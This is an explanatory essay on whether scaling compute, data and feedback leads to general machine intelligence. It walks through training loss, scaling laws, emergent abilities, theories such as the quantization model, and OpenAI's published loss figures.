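# Would scaling and feedback inevitably produce advanced machine intelligence? The conditions, and how well they are understood

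## The claim that intelligence follows from scale and feedback

Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can do most of the mental work a person can, across subjects, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Many people who build AI systems expect such a machine to follow more or less automatically once a simple learning program has enough computation, enough varied data and some signal of how well it is doing. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a version of this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki wrote that the various techniques developers use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, the training of a predictor on a very large body of data.

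The claim has several versions, some much bolder than others, and they are hard to tell apart without a rough idea of how machines learn.

### How training works

A neural network is a long mathematical formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion. The parameters start out random, so the output is noise at first, and nobody then sets them by hand. According to an explainer on emergence from CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, programmers specify how the network learns from data but never how it should produce a given result.

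*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides the set-up into four parts: the architecture (the form of the formula), the data, the task (a number that scores the network on the data) and the learning rule. Under the learning rule, the computer uses backpropagation to calculate whether a small increase in each parameter would improve or worsen the score, and by how much. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that helps and repeats the process with the next batch of data. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It grows with the size of the network and the amount of data, because each piece of data has to pass through the formula.

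For a language model, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a part of one. Take the sentence "Apples grow on trees". The model receives the first three words and returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. If there are 50,000 entries and the parameters are still random, "trees" gets something like 1 in 50,000. Later in training it might get 1 in 8, and later still 1 in 2. The penalty is what Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, calls surprisal: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. In this example it falls from about 15.6 bits to 3 bits and then to 1. The loss is the average penalty over a text of T tokens:

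loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

If the losses on three successive words are 1, 2 and 6 bits, the average loss is 3 bits. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among 2³ = 8 equally likely words. The perplexity is therefore 8, and loss is also called "log-perplexity". Researchers quote the loss on text not in the training data, since a model can do well on text it was trained on just by memorising it.

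In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen gives rough figures for how a language model's loss, measured in bits per character, falls as it learns. A model that guesses at random among all possible characters has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers the loss to around 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People score about 0.7 on the same task, and Branwen suspects that the last fractions of a bit require real thinking.

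All of this is pretraining, and the result is a base model. Pretraining is convenient because ordinary text supplies both the question and the answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't come with answers. The system tries something, such as a whole solution to a maths problem, and receives a score. The learning rule then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This works without anyone knowing the right action in advance, but someone has to design the scoring. That is easy where a program can check the answer, as in much of maths and coding. It is harder for an essay, where developers often rely on human ratings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having to design the scoring would slow development if next-word prediction stopped being enough (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind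 every AI breakthrough*, 2023).

Leading developers now do both in two stages, the second building on the first. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that OpenAI became confident in the second stage in mid-2023, when a project named RLSlow produced the first results suggesting that the company could scale the training of reasoning models. These are pretrained models that have learned to work through a problem in intermediate steps.

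### The scaling hypothesis and its history

Scaling means increasing the model's size, the data and the training compute without changing the basic method. The weak form of the scaling hypothesis is that loss then falls by a predictable amount. The strong form is that new abilities keep appearing as loss falls, until the system has general intelligence.

The strong form is a much larger claim than the weak form. The weak form concerns a single average, and it could be true of a model that used all its extra capacity on rare surnames and postcodes. The strong form requires that lowering the average also produces skills. Branwen argues that it might, because sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once. (Branwen uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for a different view, which he ascribed to the laboratory DeepMind in 2020, that researchers must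 first invent the right algorithms module by module and can then scale each one.) Neither form covers values. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he did not expect good values to come from scale, because prediction is about facts.

The idea that AI mostly lacked hardware is decades older than language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec reached this view in the early 1970s, when he found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were sufficient and the field instead lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

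In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, which makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion. Extrapolating from the fall in computer prices, he expected machines with that much power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

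The estimate was less certain than the arithmetic suggests. By Moravec's own account, it had been one trillion operations per second in the 1970s and ten trillion in the mid-1980s, and the last tenfold rise came from comparing volumes instead of counting neurons. The forecast date barely moved because computing had become cheaper faster than he had assumed. But the forecast covers only computing power. Moravec thought of the growing computer as a platform for evolving the algorithms, which is a hope about software that doesn't follow from the retina calculation.

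Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, supplied the missing argument about software in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He found the same pattern in computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their own knowledge of the subject, which helped for a while, but more general methods using far more computation eventually outperformed them. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for example, methods with hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton concluded that two kinds of method, search and learning, keep improving as computation grows. He chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so they are good evidence that it can occur but weaker evidence of how often it does.

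*The Bitter Lesson* also does not endorse language models. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), another interview with Amodei, Patel paraphrased Sutton as objecting, roughly, that a machine with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet, so the industry is scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that models train on trillions of tokens, more words than any person ever encounters. But he argued that a person starts with a brain already shaped by evolution while a model starts from random numbers, so pretraining belongs somewhere between evolution and individual learning. He guessed that the difference probably does not matter. The question is important because, if Sutton is right, developers could run out of useful data or money well before the present method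 produces general intelligence.

Branwen's essay came a year after Sutton's, in response to GPT-3. The model was 117 times the size of GPT-2, with much the same design and the same next-word task, and it could learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which OpenAI had not designed it to do. Branwen had once dismissed the scaling hypothesis as numerology and had expected the gains to taper off before models reached this size, but now conceded that he had been wrong.

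### What "emergent" means

People call abilities like GPT-3's skill at new tasks "emergent", a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the broad sense, as CSET explains, an ability is emergent if it came from training and nobody programmed it. For example, trained models know that apples grow on trees, though no engineer entered that fact. By this standard, everything a neural network can do is emergent.

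The narrow sense comes from a 2022 paper, mainly by researchers then at Google. It covers abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The standard example is three-digit addition. Models could hardly do it until they reached a certain size, and then their scores jumped. Other researchers have since argued that the jump looks sudden because the scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers.

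The strong scaling hypothesis requires only the broad sense. It could be true even if abilities arrived one after another on a smooth, predictable schedule. The narrow sense concerns whether anyone can predict them. An ability that nobody programmed may therefore still have been predictable, though popular writers on the subject often assume otherwise.

Some scientists want a stricter test than either. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adopt a proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that an ability should count as emergent only if researchers can find a compact internal mechanism that explains it. Nobody has checked for such a mechanism behind most of the 137 emergent abilities that the 2022 paper catalogued.

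### What "inevitable" could mean

Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher whom Branwen quotes, said of one such ability, learning to learn, "You can't stop it." He had just listed the conditions: a system with memory, reinforcement learning that shapes the memory, and a series of related tasks. Inevitability here means that training yields intelligence if certain conditions hold.

The other reading is a historical prediction that the conditions will in fact be met. Sutton relies on this reading when he writes that "massively more computation inevitably becomes available", which is a claim about chip factories and prices rather than about learning.

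Either claim can be true without the other. A war could wreck the chip supply without making the conditional claim false, or the world could build every planned data centre and find that the method stalls. Amodei has doubts of both kinds. In 2026 he told Patel that he was 90% sure of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt was about events such as an invasion of Taiwan, where much of the world's chip manufacturing is. The other half was about whether skills learned on checkable tasks would fully carry over to tasks like writing a novel, which have no answer to check.

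### The candidate conditions

The conditional claim is of little use unless its conditions are specified. Amodei specified them in a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and listed its seven items for Patel: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that one can keep scaling, and two technical items that keep the computation numerically stable. Regrouping these items and adding the ways Branwen thought the claim might fail gives five conditions.

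1. A flexible enough model. The network has to be capable of representing the skill at all. Branwen worried that abstraction might need an entirely different architecture, and some older designs do have trouble using text from far back in a passage.
2. Data that demand varied skills. GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, trained on a narrow range of literary text and, as Amodei remembers it, generalised poorly to other kinds. Generalisation came with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sweep of web pages.
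3. A training method that finds the skills. A network that could represent addition may still settle for memorising sums. Numerical stability belongs here too.
4. Enough compute, which takes in both the size of the model and the length of training. The amount needed might turn out to be absurd.
5. A usable feedback signal. In pretraining this is the next word and in reinforcement learning it is the score. Amodei's best guess in 2023 at what a future failure would look like was a fault here: common words might dominate the average so heavily that the rare tokens that matter most for, say, expert programming get lost in it.

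The third condition, like any other, is useful only if researchers can check it before they know the outcome. If the only evidence that a method finds skills is that skills appear, then "training yields intelligence when the conditions hold" is true by definition, and no experiment can test it.

### Levels of understanding

How well researchers understand this depends on the test applied. The least demanding test is explaining a result afterwards. Branwen does this for GPT-3, suggesting that a large network contains many small candidate solutions and that, with enough data, genuine arithmetic becomes a simpler fit than a giant table of memorised sums. The explanation is plausible, but on whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, Branwen's answer was "Not that I know of."

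Developers can predict a model's average performance surprisingly well. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that they can sometimes forecast its loss to several significant figures. Predicting when a specific ability will appear is harder. He compared it to the weather, where averages are steady but conditions on a particular day are hard to predict. Predicting the date also requires knowing how large a model some company will choose to train next year, which CSET rightly treats as a question of economics.

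Another question is what changes inside a network when it becomes able to add. Amodei said in 2023 that some continuous process seemed to be going on behind the sudden improvement, but "I don't understand it at all." In September 2026, Pachocki still opened an essay under the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand".

These kinds of knowledge do not have to arrive in order. Engineers built working steam engines before anyone had developed thermodynamics, a comparison that Simon and colleagues make. They call present understanding "primitive" and say that practitioners found their training methods largely by trial and error. They are still optimistic, because researchers can record every parameter of a neural network at every step, which leaves complexity as the obstacle. The theory they expect would mainly describe coarse averages, as physics does for a gas. They leave the inner workings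 of particular networks to a separate field, mechanistic interpretability, which they liken to biology. Their programme could therefore succeed in explaining why loss falls so smoothly without letting anyone predict which ability the next model will have.

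## Mathematical arguments that better prediction requires general ability

The strong scaling hypothesis needs some reason to think that a lower average prediction error brings skills with it. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. A model's expected loss equals the entropy of the text plus the model's divergence from the process that produced the text.
2. The entropy is fixed, so a model can improve only by capturing more of that process.
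3. Some of the text is predictable only to a reader who reasons.
4. A model with a low enough loss must therefore reason.

### Loss, entropy and compression

The opening step is a theorem. Let p be the true probability of each possible next token and q the probability that the model gives it. Since log(1/q) = log(1/p) + log(p/q), averaging over the tokens that really occur gives

expected loss = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q) = entropy + KL divergence

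Entropy is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the true probabilities exactly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or excess loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Suppose the answer to some question is "yes" three-quarters of the time and "no" otherwise. The entropy is 0.81 bits, so no model can average a lower loss than that. A model that gives the two answers equal probability has a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.19 is excess.

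A good predictor is also a good compressor. Storing a token takes about log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the model gave it. A million characters that fill 1,000 kilobytes uncompressed therefore shrink to 250 kilobytes at a loss of 2 bits per character, and to about 88 at 0.7. Decompressing the file requires a copy of the model. Any regularity the model finds in the text makes the file shorter. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a report by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training models, describes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team as treating pretraining in these terms. The report uses the idea to explain why small improvements in loss can bring large changes in behaviour.

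*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) supports the premise that some text demands reasoning with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to be either group, but people have no doubt that it means the councilmen, because they know that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen dislike violence. The answer to who feared violence therefore has zero entropy, and a model that gives each group equal probability has an excess loss of log 2, or one bit. Ordinary text doesn't include a question about the pronoun, so the argument assumes that a model that misunderstands it will also make worse predictions about the text nearby.

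### What one skill is worth

Errors that any reader would notice can barely affect a model's average prediction error. *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares a model that picks "he" or "she" at random with one that always matches the pronoun to the name. The difference is obvious to a reader, but it changes the average by less than 0.02 bits per character. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences earlier adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen writes that "the last bits are deepest" because what is left to learn after spelling and common phrases includes causality, planning and other people's motives.

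The same calculation also gives a reason to doubt the argument, because learning a general ability may reduce the average loss very little. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model without arithmetic assigns equal probability to each of the ten digits. Its loss on those tokens is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Learning arithmetic cuts this to zero, but the average loss falls by only 2.3/10,000 = 0.00023 nats. The model could reduce its average loss by the same amount if it got better at guessing rare surnames, cutting its loss by 0.23 nats on one token in 1,000.

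One reply is that training depends on the error at each token, not just on the average error. A trillion tokens of text would contain 100 million arithmetic tokens, each contributing its full error to the parameter updates, so the signal from arithmetic is large in absolute terms despite being a small share of the total.

The example also shows what "low enough" means. Excess loss can't be negative, so good predictions elsewhere can't cancel it out, and a model whose average excess is below 0.00023 nats must know at least some arithmetic. For a skill that matters on one token in ten million, the threshold is 0.00000023 nats. Nobody can measure excess loss that precisely, because nobody knows the entropy of text. Arora and Goyal point out that entropy can't be computed from the text itself, since a surprising word may reflect either the model's ignorance or the writer's free choice, and telling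 which requires human judgment. They use a figure of 1.61 nats per token, extrapolated from a fitted scaling law to infinite size. This figure depends on how the text is split into tokens, and it assumes that an infinitely large model with infinite data would predict perfectly. Experiments with people are no more precise. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess upcoming characters and estimated the entropy at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, a range thousands of times wider than the loss from not knowing arithmetic in the example.

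Matching people's average loss would not prove that a model has general ability either. Branwen asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicted every string as well as a person does, but that is a much stronger condition than an equal average. A model that gained 0.01 nats over people by recalling more names could lack about forty skills that each reduce average loss as much as arithmetic does, and still match people's average.

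### From a possible skill to a learned one

Even if a skill would improve prediction of the text, training still has to find it. Mathematicians proved decades ago that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. But such results do not specify how training would reach the approximation, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory. For example, a network can do addition on a clock face compactly by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. The proof that this works takes a few lines, but Zhao adds that it doesn't show that gradient descent, the standard learning rule, must find the solution quickly.

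Whether a model learns a task also depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) summarises work in which models of the same size, differing only in their random starting parameters, tend either to solve a given task reliably or to fail it completely. The paper's own experiments used Pythia, a public family of language models, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. They linked sudden gains during training to the model learning which earlier words to attend to for the task. Since some models of a given size succeed, that size is large enough for the skill, and the failures must come from training. But the share of successful models rises with size, which also supports the scaling hypothesis.

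Memorising may also take less space in a network than understanding. In Zhao's illustration, a network learns addition modulo 5, where sums wrap round after 4, from three examples: 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2. A table of these answers and the true rule both have zero training loss, but only the rule gives the right answer, 1, for 2+4. Which takes less space depends on the number of cases. Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition takes up. On that estimate, memorising would take less space for all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, but the rule would take less for the 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers. The usual reply, that internet text is far too varied to memorise, is plausible for arithmetic, and experiments on "grokking" have found small networks switching from a table to a rule long after they had fitted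 their training data. The reply is less convincing for skills that come up only a few hundred times in all the training text.

The problem is harder when predicting the text never requires the skill. Zhao's short impossibility proof considers a kind of input that has zero probability in training but does occur in use. It compares two possible worlds with identical training data but opposite correct answers on that input. Any learner behaves identically in both worlds because it receives the same data, so it must be wrong in one of them. Low loss on human writing therefore guarantees nothing about problems unlike any that people have written about, unless one adds an assumption about what the two kinds of problem share. Most people who expect general intelligence from scale do make such an assumption, usually that the simplest rule that fits the text will also hold beyond it. That may well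 be true, but it doesn't follow from the loss formula.

Branwen's earlier doubts were partly about how much computation the approach would need. The argument seemed logically impeccable, but AI theory already had universal methods that could solve everything in principle yet would need a computer larger than the universe. The "reward is enough" hypothesis makes a similar argument about maximising reward in a rich environment, and it also leaves open how much computation this would take.

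### Many sudden gains, one smooth curve

To estimate the cost, one needs a model of how skills add up to loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed one with three assumptions. Knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which a network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most useful pieces first. And the frequency with which prediction calls on the k-th piece follows a power law:

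p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and the zeta function ζ just makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction depends on a single skill, and that learning the skill cuts the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model with the first n skills still pays the extra b − a whenever one of the others comes up. Its excess loss is therefore (b − a) times the sum of p(k) over all k greater than n. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

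excess loss ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

This is a power law, the same form that researchers find when they fit scaling laws to real models. With α = 1 and b − a = 1, it gives the following values.

| Skills learned | Excess loss | Fall from learning the next skill | Fall as a share of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0050 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.0000006 | 0.1% |

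The model goes from useless to competent at skill number 101 in one step, but this lowers the average loss by only 1%. Hundreds of such drops look like a smooth curve on a graph, so average loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly.

Two further assumptions relate loss to model size and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills grows in proportion to model size, and excess loss falls as a power of size with exponent α. If a skill needs some minimum number of examples, rare skills need more text, and the exponent for data is smaller, α/(α+1). These assumptions would also allow forecasts of when a skill will appear. For example, a skill that needs 1,000 examples and helps with one token in ten million should appear after about ten billion tokens. Michaud and colleagues note that such a forecast requires an estimate of how often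 the skill would help prediction. Nobody has that estimate for a skill such as designing an experiment.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of bits. One part of the string indicated the subtask, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in the rest was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. They trained small networks of 10 to 500 neurons on up to five million examples. Average loss fell roughly as the theory predicts, while performance on each subtask stayed flat and then improved abruptly, with the more common subtasks improving first. This shows that the mechanism can work. But the researchers built the separate skills and the power law into the task, so the result isn't evidence that language has the same structure.

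Their evidence on language is much weaker. Across six Pythia models, loss scaled as model size to the power −0.083 (they left out a seventh model, which did not fit). If the theory holds, skill frequencies should fall off with exponent −1.083. To test this, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parameters. Some groups were recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with exponent −1.24, which the researchers consider close enough given an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But that uncertainty is more than twice the 0.083 that the test was meant to confirm. Most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of one. The theory can accommodate this if those tokens depend on many skills, though the researchers concede that a process with no discrete skills may be the simpler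 explanation.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports another mismatch. The quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative domino model, in which skills are learned one after another. This makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published results, but the model fails in other cases, and the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling.

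Another explanation of the power law relies on the statistics of the data rather than on separate skills. A dataset can be broken down into independent patterns of variation, ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for. In large collections of natural text and images, the sizes of these patterns fall off as a power law. A purely linear network provably learns each pattern at a speed proportional to the pattern's size, so a bigger model or a longer training run learns more of the smaller patterns, and the loss follows the same curve. Artificial data with a different distribution of pattern sizes produce a different curve. On this view, the exponent depends mainly on the data, and any flexible enough architecture will show something similar, although better designs still do somewhat better. The extension from linear networks to real ones is a conjecture, and nobody has yet explained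 well why natural data have this structure. If this view is right, a smooth scaling law is weak evidence about intelligence, since it would appear for any data with a long tail of small patterns.

### Combining skills

Most real tasks need several skills at once, but the quantization model treats skills as independent. In Arora and Goyal's theory of skill combinations, each piece of text requires k skills drawn at random from a long list, and multiple-choice questions test whether a language model understands the text. The key assumption is that the language model's average loss on these questions matches its excess loss on ordinary prediction to within a factor of about 1.1.

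A model that misreads only 10% of texts could still fail completely at some skills, if those texts contained every use of them. The main theorem limits how many skills can fail this way. Each text mixes skills at random, so a small set of misread texts can't contain most of the uses of many different skills. If each text needs eight skills, the theorem's inequality implies that, for at least 80% of skills, this model misreads no more than about 31% of the texts that use the skill. With sixteen skills per text, the limit falls to about 24%. The guarantee is stronger for text that needs more skills, which fits the common belief among developers that high-quality text is more useful for training.

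The result for combinations follows from joining the texts in pairs and treating each pair of skills as one compound skill. A joined text has twice the loss of a single one, so if scaling has halved the loss, the calculation for pairs gives the same result as it did for single skills. Arora and Goyal use a fitted scaling law in which a tenfold increase in both model size and data roughly halves excess loss. A model scaled up tenfold would then be as good at pairs of skills as the original model was at single ones. A hundredfold increase would do the same for groups of four, and a thousandfold increase for groups of eight.

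Their example starts with a model that is fairly good at 10,000 skills after training on ten billion tokens. Scaled up to ten trillion tokens, it would handle most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups, far more than any training text could contain, so the model would have to combine skills in ways it had never encountered. This is an argument against the view that language models only repeat what they have read.

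The theory, however, assumes that models generalise rather than deriving this from first principles. It starts from the scaling law, which describes loss on unseen text, and works out what that implies for combinations of skills. Its guarantees cover only text drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and they hold even if some skills and combinations are never learned. The theory is also hard to use for predicting any particular ability, because a general scaling law gives only the total loss and can't be used to work out how fast loss falls within a field such as mathematics.

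### Theories of emergence from 2026

Several recent works try to study emergence mathematically by asking what happens to a model as its size goes to infinity. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's performance as a function of the amount of data, the number of parameters and the number of training steps. In the paper's definition, a model displays "emergent intelligence" if this function approaches a limit as all three grow without bound. A scaling law then describes how fast the function approaches that limit.

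They prove that the limit exists under three conditions. The loss function must be smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no dips above the lowest point). The data must be independent samples from one fixed distribution. Beyond some depth, the network's layers must stop amplifying differences between inputs and converge quickly towards a common operation. They calculate that a design like GPT-2's can meet the condition on layers but one like GPT-1's can't, because the two designs place a rescaling step at different points in each layer.

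This result is useful for understanding which designs stay stable as they get deeper, but it proves much less about intelligence than its terminology implies. The definition requires performance to approach some limit, however poor that limit is. A program that always gives the same answer would qualify, because its performance is constant. The convexity condition is also restrictive, since the loss of a real deep network is not convex in its parameters.

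*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) starts from properties that hold in the limit of infinite scale. If a model's score on such a property approaches 1 as scale grows, it must eventually pass any threshold below 1, and a known rate of approach gives a bound on the scale at which it does. For example, if the score falls short of 1 by 100/√s at scale s, it reaches 0.9 at a scale of one million and 0.99 at a hundred million. On this account, emergence depends partly on where an observer sets the threshold. The theorem assumes that the ability exists in the limit and that the rate at which models approach it is known, but these are the things people want to find out about an ability that no model has yet shown.

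Zhao similarly considers an ideal model, with unlimited size, data and training, that beats the pass mark on some task by a certain margin. A real model can do the task once its errors from imperfect training, limited size and limited data total less than that margin. Zhao calls the formula for these errors schematic, and lists forecasting a threshold from small models as an open problem.

No theorem in any of these works gives a loss, a model size or a quantity of data at which general intelligence begins. To prove such a theorem, somebody would have to specify which tasks count as general intelligence, show that the training text rewards the skills those tasks need, and bound how long training takes to find those skills. Even then, the threshold would be sensitive to the entropy of text. Michaud and colleagues fitted a power law to total loss, and with their exponent, making a model ten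 times larger cuts the loss by 17%. The scaling law that Arora and Goyal use first subtracts 1.61 nats as an estimate of the entropy, and under that law the same increase in size cuts the part of the remaining loss that depends on model size by 54%.

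## Measurements of loss as models grow

Researchers test the weak form of the scaling hypothesis by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their losses and extending it to predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. They have published such tests since 2020. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also released the losses of their leading models, so researchers can now compare loss with what those models can do.

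### The public scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, provided the other two were not holding the model back. For a model with N parameters (leaving out those that merely encode tokens and their positions), the fit was

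loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Making the model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a fall of 16%. Within a broad range, the shape of the network, whether deep and narrow or shallow and wide, had little effect on the loss. According to the fit, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five and a half times larger and increase the training data less than twofold.

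This formula can't hold forever, because it allows the loss to approach zero and text has some entropy. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest achievable loss, an estimate of the text's entropy. A/N^a is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^b is the loss added because it has seen a finite amount of text. Enlarging only the model reduces the first of these added losses but not the second.

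DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The team used similar compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, Chinchilla's size penalty is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.08 and its data penalty is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.16. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token, against 1.99 for Gopher. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla was much more capable, scoring 67.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher.

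The published constants were wrong, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data from one of the original paper's graphs and found that the published curve fitted them badly. The published error margins were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. A member of the original team then traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

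| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's size and data | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The published and corrected fits predict nearly the same loss for the two real models, but their predictions diverge at larger scales. For a model ten times larger than Chinchilla with ten times the data, the published fit predicts a loss of 1.81, slightly below the minimum loss the corrected fit gives for a model of any size. The two fits' estimates of the minimum loss differ by 0.13 nats, more than 500 times the effect of arithmetic on the loss in the earlier example.

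Forecasting the loss works much better than estimating the floor. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Because the forecast came before the result, it is better evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis than any curve fitted afterwards.

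### What a fit holds fixed

The constants in such a formula apply only to a series of models that share the same architecture, mixture of training text, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and test text. They also depend on competent tuning at every size. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind thought that Kaplan's team had made a tuning mistake by using one schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments, whatever the length of the run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. This was enough to change the advice, and the DeepMind analysis recommended growing model and data in roughly equal proportion.

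Developers change most of these things between one generation of models and the next. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much the changes matter. They trained small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The models had learned from different text, so their losses couldn't be compared, and Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests instead, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for the same results 12-fold, and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful filtering of data helps large models less. They also point out that much work on recipes made larger runs possible, a benefit their comparison doesn't count.

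A scaling law predicts how loss will change if a developer uses more parameters, data and compute but keeps the same method. A company's record over several years also reflects changes in its method.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki released OpenAI's loss measurements in November 2026 to support a proposal that developers use loss to set shared safety standards. The measurements cover base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, said they use this code because they know it isn't on the internet, so a model can't do well on it by memorising.

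overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The natural logarithm is the usual one for this measure, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, so e raised to minus the loss gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the right token. ("Typically" here means the geometric mean.)

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
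|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50 to 51% |

The rise from 37% to 47% understates the improvement on hard tokens, because the average includes many that are easy to predict, such as closing brackets. Suppose that four tokens in five are certain and all the loss falls on the fifth. The model with a loss of 0.99 then gives the right token a probability of about 0.7% in the hard cases, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gives it 2.2%, about three times as much. Small gains also compound over a passage. Across 100 tokens, a difference of 0.23 per token makes the correct passage e²³ times as probable, or about ten billion times.

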